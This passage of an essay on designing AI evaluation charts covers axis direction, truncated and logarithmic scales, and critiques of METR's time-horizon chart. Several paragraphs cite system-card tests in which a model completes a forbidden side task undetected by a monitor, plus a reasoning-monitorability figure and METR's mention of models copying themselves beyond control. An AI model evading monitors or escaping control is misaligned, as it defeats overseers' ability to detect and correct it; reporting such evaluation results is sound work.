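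| Format | Clinicians with both answers right | Researchers with both answers right | Wrong treatment chosen for pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Better" | 68% | 68% | 8.1% |
| "More" | 62% | 64% | 13.7% |
| "Normed" | 61% | 54% | 22.5% |

The "better" format did best, but its advantage over "more" could be due to chance. Across all the questions, the odds of a correct answer were 1.25 times as high with "better" as with "more". The 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation, was 0.81 to 1.93, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The experiment is therefore consistent with either a substantial benefit or a small harm from making every scale point the same way. The advantage of "better" over "normed" was clearer, with the odds of a correct answer 1.55 times as high and an interval of 1.01 to 2.38.

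Even with the "better" format, one respondent in twelve chose the wrong treatment for pain. This may be because treatment X was better for physical function and treatment Y for pain, so anyone who assumed that one treatment was better for both would have made a mistake in any format. Only the gap between 8.1% and 13.7% can reflect the direction of the scale. If the gap is real, it is worrying, because these readers were specialists and most people who see an AI safety chart have far less practice.

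Patients have trouble with mixed directions too. The systematic review *Visualization formats of patient-reported outcome measures in clinical practice* describes a study of 40 brain tumour patients in Austria, who saw their own questionnaire scores as coloured bar charts. 90.0% correctly identified the overall change in their scores for emotional functioning, where higher is better, but only 74.4% did for fatigue, where higher is worse. Yet 90% of the patients called the charts very easy or rather easy to understand, which suggests that asking readers whether a chart is clear is a poor way to check whether they understood it.

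Some medical researchers recommend that all scales run in the same direction. The literature review in *Patient-reported outcomes feedback report for knee arthroplasty patients should present selective information* found that scores are easier to interpret with descriptive labels and with scales on which higher always means better. But practice still varies. *A mixed methods study on patients' and healthcare professionals' understanding* (2026) tested hospital charts that showed patients' understanding of their illness, where a high score is good, alongside depression and anxiety, where a high score is bad.

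### Three policies for a harm rate

None of these experiments tested readers on AI safety figures, and there may be no published experiment that has. A policy for safety charts therefore has to rest on experiments that used murders, holidays and cancer treatments as their subjects, and on reasoning about how safety metrics differ from those subjects. The table applies three possible policies to the two invented models from earlier, which leak a password in 2% and 9% of tests.

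| Policy | What the chart shows | Best case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert every metric so that higher is safer | Passwords kept: 98% for model A, 91% for model B | A figure that combines several metrics | Differences between rare failures become hard to see |
| Keep the natural metric and print its direction | Passwords leaked: 2% for model A, 9% for model B | A single harm rate whose size matters | Readers who miss the label may choose the wrong model |
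| Invert the axis | Passwords leaked, with 2% drawn above 9% | Ranks, where readers expect 1 at the top | Readers who assume an ordinary axis will reverse the message |

#### Converting every metric

Only conversion satisfies both expectations, since higher points mean both more passwords kept and greater safety. It is most useful when a figure has several panels, because readers who learn the direction from one panel can apply it to the rest.

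Converting a failure rate to a success rate works only if the metric's name changes too. If a designer plots 98% and 91% but leaves the title as "password leaks", readers will think both models leak almost every time. The conversion also makes the bars look alike. Model A's bar is only 8% taller than model B's, although model B leaks four and a half times as often (9% against 2%).

Some metrics are hard to convert to a scale on which one direction means better. The BBQ bias score is best at zero, so a designer could plot its distance from zero and count a smaller distance as better. But a model that leans towards stereotypes would then look the same as one that leans equally far against them. Tests of dangerous skills are hard to convert for a different reason. A model that can find flaws in software is useful to defenders as well as attackers, so converting this skill into a "safety score"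 implies that any loss of skill is progress, which the testers may not believe. Plotting the skill level itself avoids that implication.

#### Keeping the natural metric

A harm rate in its natural form shows directly how often the model fails. It also matches the numbers in the text and in other developers' reports, so nobody has to subtract from 100 to compare them. But a taller bar means a worse model, so the policy depends on readers noticing the printed direction.

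#### Inverting the axis

An inverted axis makes sense for ranks because league tables put first place at the top, and readers expect a chart of leaderboard positions to do the same. For rates, the experiments by Woodin and colleagues and by Rho and colleagues are both evidence against inverting the axis.

Bars make the problem worse. Suppose the axis runs from 10% at the bottom to 0% at the top, and the bars grow from the bottom. Model A's bar is 8 units tall and model B's is 1 unit tall. Model A looks eight times as good, but that ratio isn't in the data and would change if the axis started at 20%. Hanging the bars from 0% at the top would make their lengths correct, but model B would then have the longer bar, so readers who judge by length and readers who judge by height could reach opposite conclusions.

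For most safety figures, the best default is to keep the natural metric and print its direction. Brundage and colleagues did not find a clear gain in accuracy from making every scale point the same way, and converting metrics makes rare failures harder to compare. Conversion is worthwhile when a single figure would otherwise mix directions, especially if the failure rates are large enough to remain visible. One could reasonably favor conversion more often, since the interval in the Brundage study is wide enough to include a real benefit.

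### Labels, arrows and colour

A label giving the axis direction helps only the people who read it. Okan, Garcia-Retamero and colleagues (2012), in *When higher bars are not larger quantities*, tested people on health-related bar charts in which bar heights conflicted with the labels or scales. People with low graph literacy (little skill at reading graphs) more often relied on bar height and neglected the titles, axis labels and scales.

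Accurate text beside a chart does not reliably prevent misreading either. O'Brien (2017), in *Interpretations of Data in Ethical vs. Unethical Data Visualizations*, gave 256 people either deceptive or accurate charts, each with an accurate explanatory paragraph, and the deceptive charts still misled readers. A note may help more when the chart is honest but its polarity is unfamiliar. Still, both studies suggest marking the direction inside the chart, close to the data.

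An axis can be labelled "safer" at one end and "less safe" at the other. This is clearer than "lower is better", which is ambiguous if the axis is inverted, because "lower" could mean a smaller number or a lower position on the page. "Safer" beside the 0% mark means the same thing whichever way the axis runs.

Arrows save space but need a label. A downward arrow beside "attack success rate" could mean that lower is better or that the rate has fallen since the last model, whereas "↓ safer" can only mean the first. *Shifting expectations for encoding rules mitigates misinterpretation of connected scatterplots* gives some experimental support for arrows in a related setting. In connected scatterplots, a line joins points in order of time, and readers often mistake its direction. Explicit arrows were the most effective way to reduce these errors, ideally combined with another cue such as animation.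 Those arrows showed the order of events, and an arrow showing which values are desirable might work less well.

Medical researchers have another useful convention in the forest plot, a chart that shows each study's estimate of a treatment's effect as a point with a horizontal line for its uncertainty. A vertical line marks no difference between the treatments. The designer usually labels one side "favours treatment" and the other "favours control", so readers can tell which treatment did better without knowing whether the outcome was survival or death. The labels have to match the outcome, because a reduction in deaths and an increase in survival fall on opposite sides of the line.

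The same design would suit a comparison of two AI models. Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmful responses 1.49 percentage points less often than Opus 4, and refused harmless requests 0.03 points more often. A chart of these differences could put "favours Opus 4.1" to the left of zero and "favours Opus 4" to the right. Both metrics are better when lower, so both points would fall on the correct side without conversion. For a metric that is better when higher, such as accuracy, the designer would need to reverse the sign of the difference and should explain the change in a note. The chart would show only differences, so readers would still need the original rates to judge how safe either model is.

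Colour can reinforce a label. In the Austrian study, bars were red if a score had passed a threshold for clinical importance and green if it had not. All 40 patients understood the colours for physical function and pain, and 92.5% understood them for emotional function and fatigue. These figures are higher than those for overall change, but the questions were different, so they do not prove that colour is easier to read than direction. Clinicians interviewed for *From statistics to clinics* also suggested traffic-light colours, either on the data points or as bands in the background.

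Colour is less useful on its own. Red and green look alike to many colour-blind readers, and McNutt and colleagues warn that designers who ignore colour vision can send different messages to different audiences. AI developers often use colour to distinguish models, so a red bar might mean a dangerous result or a competitor's model. Traffic-light colours also require a threshold. Colouring a 2% leak rate green implies that 2% is acceptable, which is a stronger claim than saying 2% is safer than 9%. Unless the testers have set a limit and can defend it, a neutral colour with "safer" printed at the end of the axis is more honest.

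## Setting the range and spacing of the axis

After choosing which way an axis runs, a designer has to decide where it starts and ends and how to space the values in between. These choices usually make a difference look larger or smaller than it is, but seldom reverse a chart's message.

### Why bars need a zero baseline

A bar shows a value by its length, so readers expect a bar that is twice as long to mean twice as much. That holds only if the axis starts at zero. A higher baseline cuts the same amount off every bar, and a short bar loses a larger share of its length than a long one. If two models score *a* and *b* and the axis starts at *c*, the ratio of the second bar to the first is:

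(*b* − *c*) ÷ (*a* − *c*)

A designer can produce almost any ratio between the lengths of two bars by changing where the axis starts, without changing the data. Suppose model A resists 97% of attacks and model B resists 99%. On an axis that starts at zero, B's bar is about 2% longer than A's. It is twice as long if the axis starts at 95%, three times as long at 96%, and five times as long at 96.5%.

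A second chart could show the attacks that succeed, 3% for A and 1% for B, with bars starting at zero. The ratio is again 3 to 1, but the longer bar now belongs to the less safe model. The match is a coincidence, because only a baseline of 96% gives that ratio in the first chart. In the second chart, the ratio comes from the data, since out of 1,000 attacks, 30 get through A's defences and 10 get through B's.

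Edward Tufte, who writes on chart design, defined the "lie factor" as the size of the effect in a graphic divided by the size of the effect in the data. In the truncated chart, B's bar is 200% longer than A's but its score is only 2.06% higher, so the lie factor is about 97. In the failure chart, the bar and the rate both fall by two-thirds, so the lie factor is 1.

The failure chart is fairer for a safety reader because the harm depends on how many attacks get through, but it can cause needless alarm when both rates are low. For example, Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a test of whether a model can complete a forbidden side task without a monitor noticing. When the monitor could not see the model's reasoning, Opus 4.8 succeeded roughly 5% of the time and its predecessor, Opus 4.7, roughly 2%. On a chart starting at zero, the bar for Opus 4.8 would be about 2.5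 times as tall. Anthropic calls the newer model's rate "moderately higher" and adds that all the rates are low in absolute terms.

The top of the axis affects whether readers notice that stealthy success is rare. On an axis from 0% to 6%, the longer bar nearly fills the panel, while on an axis from 0% to 100%, both bars are very short. The ratio of the lengths is the same in both charts, but the 0% to 6% axis makes stealthy success look common. Printing the rates on the bars helps with either axis.

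### Experiments on truncated axes

Writers on charts disagree about whether the axis must start at zero on charts other than bar charts. Darrell Huff, in *How to Lie with Statistics*, wanted a zero on every chart of positive values. Others exempt line charts because a line shows values by position rather than length. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2020) reviewed this argument and used three online experiments to test whether line charts should be exempt.

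In Correll and colleagues' first experiment, 40 people each saw 48 simple charts, half of them bar charts and half line charts. The vertical axis started at 0%, 25% or 50%. Participants rated on a five-point scale how different the values were or how quickly they were changing. Ratings rose with each increase in the axis's starting value. Starting at 25% instead of 0% added 0.36 points on average. Ratings did not differ significantly between bar and line charts.

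The participants correctly identified which value was larger, or whether values were rising, 98% of the time. Many also understood truncation, since 78% correctly answered a question about it in a separate test of graph reading. The higher baseline still made the differences seem bigger to them, a clear case of message exaggeration without message reversal.

The second experiment tested two common remedies on 32 new participants. One design put a visible break in the axis and the bars, and the other faded the bars out towards the bottom to suggest that they continued. Neither reduced the ratings significantly compared with ordinary truncated bars. The overall test for a difference between designs fell just short of the usual significance threshold, and the sample was small, so a minor effect is still possible.

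To check whether people were ignoring the axis, the researchers asked another 25 people to type in the values of the first and last bars before giving a rating. The exaggeration persisted even when people reported the numbers accurately.

The researchers reject the rule that every axis should start at zero. They argue that no single visual size is correct for a difference, because its importance depends on the subject. They reproduce a chart of average global temperature whose axis ran from 0 to over 100 degrees Fahrenheit, which flattened more than a century of warming into a nearly level line. A small change in a share price can likewise mean a large gain or loss. They also cite Witt, who found that people judged the size of effects most accurately when the axis covered 1.5 standard deviations, a measure of the data's spread. A much wider axis hid real effects.

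This argument is persuasive for temperature, because zero on the Fahrenheit scale is arbitrary. It is weaker for a failure rate, where zero means that no failures occurred. Designers of safety charts can also often enlarge a difference honestly by plotting failures instead of successes. Truncation is most useful for scores in the middle of the scale, where plotting failures helps little. On an axis that starts at zero, success rates of 62% and 65% look alike, and so do the corresponding failure rates of 38% and 35%.

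Participants also rated charts with no subject matter. The experiments did not test readers who know that a one-point rise in a failure rate means thousands more harmful responses, and those readers might judge a chart differently.

### Showing readers both views

If both a full axis and a truncated one can mislead, a designer could show both. Ritchie, Wigdor and Chevalier (2019), in *A Lie Reveals the Truth*, tested an interactive way to do this, called Perceptual Glimpses. When the reader presses and holds a control, the chart changes smoothly to the other axis, and it changes back on release. They expected the full axis to work best as the opening view because it would anchor readers to an undistorted first impression.

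The online study collected 75 usable responses from each of four groups. Everyone saw the same data on safe drinking water in two invented towns and rated how much better one town was, from 1 ("slightly") to 5 ("substantially"). The difference was small, so a high rating overstated it. In a later laboratory study, 20 students, five per group, checked a series of claims against charts, two of which exaggerated a small difference.

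| Chart shown | Mean rating online (lower means less exaggeration) | Students misled at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Full axis only | 1.61 | 0 of 5 |
| Truncated axis only | 2.81 | 2 of 5 |
| Full axis first, then truncated | 2.12 | 3 of 5 |
| Truncated axis first, then full | 1.88 | 0 of 5 |

Both interactive versions had lower mean ratings than the truncated chart alone, but only the version that opened with the truncated axis was significantly lower. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The two interactive versions did not differ significantly from each other, so the study does not establish that the order matters, and the laboratory groups were far too small to show whether it does.

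The students' comments suggest a possible reason. Some who saw the full axis first found it uninformative because the bars looked the same, and put more trust in the later zoomed-in view. Ritchie and colleagues recommend marking any view that could mislead and printing exact values on the full view to make it more informative.

The full axis, however, made a small but important fall hard to see. Students judged whether the chart supported the claim that a recession had caused a rapid decline in US economic output. Three of the five students who had only the full axis thought the chart definitely did not support it, while 14 of the 15 others thought it gave at least some support. A fall that is small relative to the whole economy can still be a serious recession. A full axis could also make a small rise in a dangerous behaviour hard to see.

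System cards are mostly static documents, so a developer would have to print the two views side by side, an arrangement the study did not test. The study also required online participants to use the control before answering, but many ordinary readers never use the controls on an interactive chart. If such a chart opens with the truncated axis, those readers will see only that view.

### Logarithmic axes

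Moving the baseline doesn't help when results differ by factors of ten or a hundred. On a 10 cm linear axis from 0% to 10%, failure rates of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% sit 0.01 cm, 0.1 cm, 1 cm and 10 cm from zero. Readers will not be able to tell the first two apart.

A logarithmic axis places each value according to its logarithm, which for base 10 is the power to which 10 must be raised to give that value. The logarithms of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 are −2, −1, 0 and 1, so points at these four percentages are equally spaced. Equal distances on the axis represent equal ratios rather than equal differences. The point halfway between 1% and 10% is therefore about 3.2%, whereas on a linear axis it would be 5.5%.

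A logarithmic axis makes differences between the rates of rare events visible. It also suits exponential growth, because a quantity that doubles every year rises by the same distance each year and forms a straight line. The testing group METR uses a logarithmic axis for this reason in its chart of the length of tasks that AI models can complete.

A logarithmic axis has no zero, so the designer has to mark a model with no recorded failures separately. Bars are also unsuitable, because their relative lengths depend on where the axis starts. A bar for 3% should be three times as long as a bar for 1%, but it is only about 1.5 times as long if the axis starts at 0.1%, and about 1.2 times as long if it starts at 0.01%. Points avoid this problem because they have no length.

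On a logarithmic axis, the choice between plotting successes and failures greatly affects how far apart models appear. Failure rates of 3% and 1% are about 54 times as far apart as the equivalent success rates of 97% and 99% on the same scale. A logarithmic axis therefore barely separates models when it shows success rates near 100%.

Many readers have trouble with logarithmic spacing. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano and colleagues (2020) showed people COVID-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic axis and asked which of two weeks had more deaths. About 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with about 41% of the logarithmic group. The logarithmic group also made less accurate predictions and expressed different policy preferences. But Sevi and colleagues (2020) found that the choice of axis did not affect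 support for confinement, so the effect on opinions is less certain than the effect on comprehension.

A safety chart with a logarithmic axis could cause a similar misunderstanding, because a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 1% looks the same as a fall from 1% to 0.1%. Over 1,000 uses, the first fall means 90 fewer failures and the second means 9 fewer.

### The Claude Opus 4.8 chart

In June 2026 a reader objected to a chart in the Claude Opus 4.8 system card and redrew it with a linear horizontal axis instead of a logarithmic one. The chart was most likely the one for SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software projects. It plots the share of problems each model solved against the average number of tokens (small units of text) it produced per task. Each model has several points, one for each "effort" setting, which controls how much the model reasons before answering.

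This chart shows coding ability, where higher is better, and is not evidence about safety. Anthropic based its statement that Opus 4.8 has "broadly unconcerning alignment properties" on a separate assessment of the model's behaviour.

The argument for a linear axis is that customers pay by the token. Suppose five effort settings use 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 tokens, and each doubling solves another 2% of problems. On a logarithmic axis the points form a straight line, which suggests steady returns. On a linear axis the curve flattens, and the last doubling takes up more than half the distance between the first point and the last. At the model's price of $25 per million output tokens, the first doubling adds about 13 cents to each task and the last adds a dollar, for the same gain. The argument is stronger for Anthropic's results, where Opus 4.8 peaked at the second-highest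 setting and did about equally well at the highest, because a logarithmic axis visually understates the cost of that last, unproductive step.

The original logarithmic scale has advantages for comparing models. If the settings span a wide range, a linear axis crowds the low-effort points together at the left. On a logarithmic axis, the horizontal gap between two models at the same score shows how many times as many tokens one of them needs. Anthropic stated the scale in the caption, and redrawing the axis does not change any model's score.

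At least one reader, the blogger thezvi, drew a modest conclusion from the original, writing in *Claude Opus 4.8* that extra effort could make up for "about one model cycle" and little more. This agrees with Anthropic's caption, which says that Opus 4.8 at minimum effort matched Opus 4.7's best result.

Anthropic's choice was reasonable for researchers comparing models, but a linear axis would have served customers better. Anthropic had just given users of its chat website control over the effort setting, so many of them had a practical reason to know what the next effort level would cost. A second panel with a linear axis, or the average cost printed beside each point, would have shown them.

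One safety figure in the card also uses a logarithmic horizontal axis, which shows the average length of a model's written reasoning. The figure plots how often a judge model could find the expected solution path in that reasoning, a sign that people could monitor it. Anthropic reports that monitorability increases with effort, but equal steps along the axis represent increasingly large additions to the reasoning's length.

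### Choosing a scale and keeping it

*How we chart it*, an unsigned web guide to AI charts, suggests a logarithmic axis once values span a hundredfold range, and a linear one for percentages in every case. The second rule suits benchmark scores but is too strict for rare failures, since 0.01% and 1% are both percentages and differ by a factor of a hundred. For safety figures, the following rules fit the evidence better:

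- Start bars at zero. If success rates are too close together to compare, plot the failure rates from zero.
- If neither version separates the results, use points on a truncated axis and print the values. Choose the range according to the smallest difference that would affect a decision, and expect some exaggeration even so.
- Use linear spacing unless the failure rates span a hundredfold range or more. For costs, use linear spacing if readers will be deciding how much to spend.
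- On a logarithmic axis, label the marks with ordinary values such as 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and add a note that each is ten times the last.

Panels that readers will compare need the same axis. In another of Anthropic's tests of hidden side tasks, Opus 4.8 went undetected in just over 1% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in 12% when the monitor couldn't. If each condition had a panel with its own range, the two bars could be equally tall, and readers would miss how much access to the reasoning improved detection.

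Changing the axis range between releases can also hide an improvement. Suppose a developer reports an 8% failure rate on an axis that ends at 10%, and a year later reports 1.6% on an axis that ends at 2%. Both bars fill four-fifths of the panel, so a reader who compares them sees no improvement. Keeping the old range solves this until the rates become too small to see. The developer can then plot the old and new models together on the new range.

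A shared axis is fair only if every model was tested the same way. When Anthropic changed its setup for BrowseComp, a test of web research, it reran the older models so that all the results in the new chart were comparable. The older models' scores therefore differ from those in earlier system cards, and Anthropic explains why beside the results.

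## Reading the METR time-horizon chart

Readers can misunderstand what an axis measures even when its range and spacing are sensible. The best-documented case in AI is the "time horizon" chart from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models. The chart plots each model's release date along the bottom and its time horizon, in seconds, minutes or hours, up the side. The time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes about half the time, but a reader who sees a model at "5 hours" can easily think that the model worked for five hours.

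### How METR makes a point on the chart

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the metric with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest was to pick out a shell script from four file names, which took a person 3 seconds. One of the longest was to speed up a program for testing trading strategies, which took 8 hours. The researchers made each point in four steps:

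1. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 1 hour and 4 hours give a length of 2 hours. For 21 tasks without usable times, the researchers estimated the length.
2. The model attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. The researchers fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near 100% success on short tasks to near 0% on long ones.
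4. They read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this formula, where *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half whatever the value of *β*.

Suppose an invented model succeeds in 80% of its attempts at 30-minute tasks and 20% of its attempts at 8-hour tasks. The odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. According to the formula, the odds equal (*h* ÷ *t*)^*β*, so with times in hours:

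(*h* ÷ 0.5)^*β* = 4 and (*h* ÷ 8)^*β* = ¼

Multiplying the two equations gives (*h*² ÷ 4)^*β* = 1, so *h* is 2. Putting 2 into the first equation gives 4^*β* = 4, so *β* is 1. The model has a 2-hour time horizon, although nobody gave it a 2-hour task. The fitted curve makes these predictions:

| Time a person needs | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's predicted success rate | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

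The curve fits two results exactly, but no curve passes through every result from METR's hundreds of tasks. The fitting program therefore searches for the *h* and *β* that best match the recorded successes and failures.

### Task length and working time

Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* (2026), an online account of METR's work, describes the goal as measuring "how long AI systems could work on their own". METR answers "No" to a question about this reading on its chart page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that works five times as fast as a person would need only one hour for a task that takes a person 5 hours, but the task would still count as 5 hours long.

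Keeping a model busy for longer doesn't raise its time horizon. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. It uses "long task" to mean something like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

A related mistake is to treat the horizon as a maximum. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page, which republishes the data, first describes a model's duration as "based on the longest task that the model can complete", then explains the logistic method correctly. A model can complete tasks much longer than its horizon, but less often. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in the original paper but completed several tasks longer than four hours.

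### Success half the time

Poleg's *The Task Horizon* redraws METR's chart and states the 50% success rate, but under "What does it show?" it says that the length of software work AI can complete "reliably" is growing exponentially. Few people would call a tool reliable if it failed half the time. About nine months after the paper, METR published a note on the metric's limitations, in which one of the main authors warns that a horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to the model. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

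METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter than those for 50%. The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days, compared with 207 days for the 50% horizons. Poleg is therefore right about the trend if 80% counts as reliable, but a reader who took the hours from the 50% chart would greatly overestimate the length of the tasks that AI can complete reliably.

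METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm on social media in May 2026. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph requiring only 50% success does not address reliability at all, and that nobody had data at 95% or 99%. METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates, but its evidence for this is thin. According to the limitations note, the 50% and 80% horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not fully independent. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, and almost none of them could be faulty. Until someone builds such a test, Marcus has the stronger argument.

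A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who could identify the first group in advance could rely on the model for those tasks, but the chart doesn't show which tasks they are.

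### Software tasks and other work

In the Transformer article *Against the METR graph*, Witkin describes people sharing the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The METR paper's first title, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, may have encouraged such broad readings. The current title adds the word "Software".

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use. According to the limitations note, horizons for maths were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. At that ratio, a model with a 5-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of about 3 to 8 minutes on visual computer use. The note puts Claude Sonnet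 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about 2 minutes.

The figure doesn't hold for all software work either. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment, and models did worse on the messier ones. Witkin points out that no model reached a 30% success rate on the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result. The researchers would presumably reply that performance improved at a similar rate on both halves, which supports the trend but doesn't address Witkin's objection about the level of performance.

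How long a task takes also depends on how well the person already knows the project. When METR gave contractors a few issues from its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR therefore advises readers to think of a 2-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For 1 September 2026, Naam estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is 133 times the estimate from OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the one from Google's. Those ratios imply real-work horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than taking it from a METR measurement, and critics questioned whether that index was suitable. They also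 suggested that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would lower the success rate for reasons unrelated to length. The exact ratios are doubtful, but METR's own results on messy tasks would lead one to expect a gap in this direction.

### The chart as a measure of danger

Some people use the chart as a warning about AI risk. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that it helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. The paper also cites Steinhardt's comparison of the chart to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that helped draw attention to climate change.

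METR gave readers some reason to make this connection. Kwa and colleagues begin their paper with the dangers of highly capable AI, such as models that help build weapons or copy themselves beyond human control. Models that can complete longer tasks could make such harms more feasible. But two models with the same time horizon could pose very different risks, because the horizon measures only whether a model can do the work, not whether it would attempt something harmful or whether safeguards would stop it.

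The limitations note has no entry on danger, though it describes speculation about the effects of a months-long horizon as "fraught". According to the note, doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work people can automate, because the remaining failures may be harder to fix. A higher point is good for a customer who wants software written but may concern someone assessing risk, so the chart is a good candidate for the label "no preferred direction". A fuller title for its vertical axis would be "Length of software task completed 50% of the time, in working time for a skilled person new to the project".

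### How precise the estimates are

METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of the interval is about 11 times the bottom. METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of random samples from the real tasks and attempts and refitting the curve to each. A sample with more hard tasks gives a shorter horizon. The limitations note says its author has "no idea" whether the model's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

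This is largely due to a shortage of long tasks. The leading models of 2025 had horizons mostly between one and four hours, and one critic counted only 14 tasks of that length in the original suite. With so few, one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. METR acknowledged in its note that the lack of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem.

METR has since enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, but models have improved faster than it could add long ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 tasks took longer than 8 hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and 4 reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally but treats the result as evidence of rapid progress. That seems right, since even the bottom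 of the interval is above the central estimate for Opus 4.5.

Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem when they reanalysed METR's data on 26 models. Tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Outside that range, longer tasks were harder. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but the two look the same on the chart's logarithmic axis because both are tenfold increases. Some of Nguyen and Fithian's estimates for models in the affected range fall outside METR's original intervals, though they do not challenge the exponential trend.

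### Objections to the human times

Witkin's harshest criticism concerns the people whose times set the vertical scale. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional contacts and got about three successful attempts per task in the largest set. It paid them by the hour, so most of them could earn more by working slowly, despite bonuses for speed. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin concludes that the human times are too long, which inflates the models' time horizons.

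METR did not comment for the article, but it also says on its chart page that the times are probably overestimates, because the contractors knew less about each task than people who do such work daily. Other errors lead to underestimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) notes in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, that METR leaves out failed human attempts, which often indicate that a task takes longer than the successful times suggest. A research note from METR (2026) estimates the effect of random errors in the task lengths. The table compares these corrections.

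| Correction | Effect on time horizons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Use the times of staff who know the code | 5 to 18 times shorter, judging by a few tasks | Kwa and colleagues |
| Count failed human attempts | 28% to 47% longer | ErnestScribbler |
| Allow for random errors in task lengths | About 30% shorter for leading models, but possibly anywhere from 0% to 60% | METR |

METR's main defence is that the trend matters more than any single horizon. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, correcting the times would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. Witkin replies that the error might vary with task length. If experts would save a far larger share of the time on long tasks than on short ones, the true trend would be shallower.

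Witkin also observes that METR's confidence intervals leave out uncertainty in the human times, which he expects to be enormous. When ErnestScribbler included it, the intervals for the horizons widened by only 14%, presumably because errors on individual tasks tend to cancel out. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is good evidence against Witkin's claim that the chart is worthless, but it is not conclusive, because ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time. The limitations note reports a similar concern from a METR colleague that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

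### The chart since May 2026

METR's chart page gives time horizons at both 50% and 80% success, and the text below the chart addresses most of the common misreadings. An update log records corrections, including one in March 2026 for a mistake in the curve fitting. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of about 16 hours, and a notice that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

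On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

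A point at "one month" may also not represent the same kind of difficulty as a point at "one hour". Cotra argues that one person has to do a typical one-hour task from start to finish, whereas a team can divide a month-long project into parts. A model that could manage 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on much larger projects by splitting them up. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need.

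## Showing low failure rates and their uncertainty

METR's intervals are wide because its test has few long tasks. A safety test can have many tasks and still leave a lot of uncertainty about the failure rate, because a well-trained model may fail only once or not at all.

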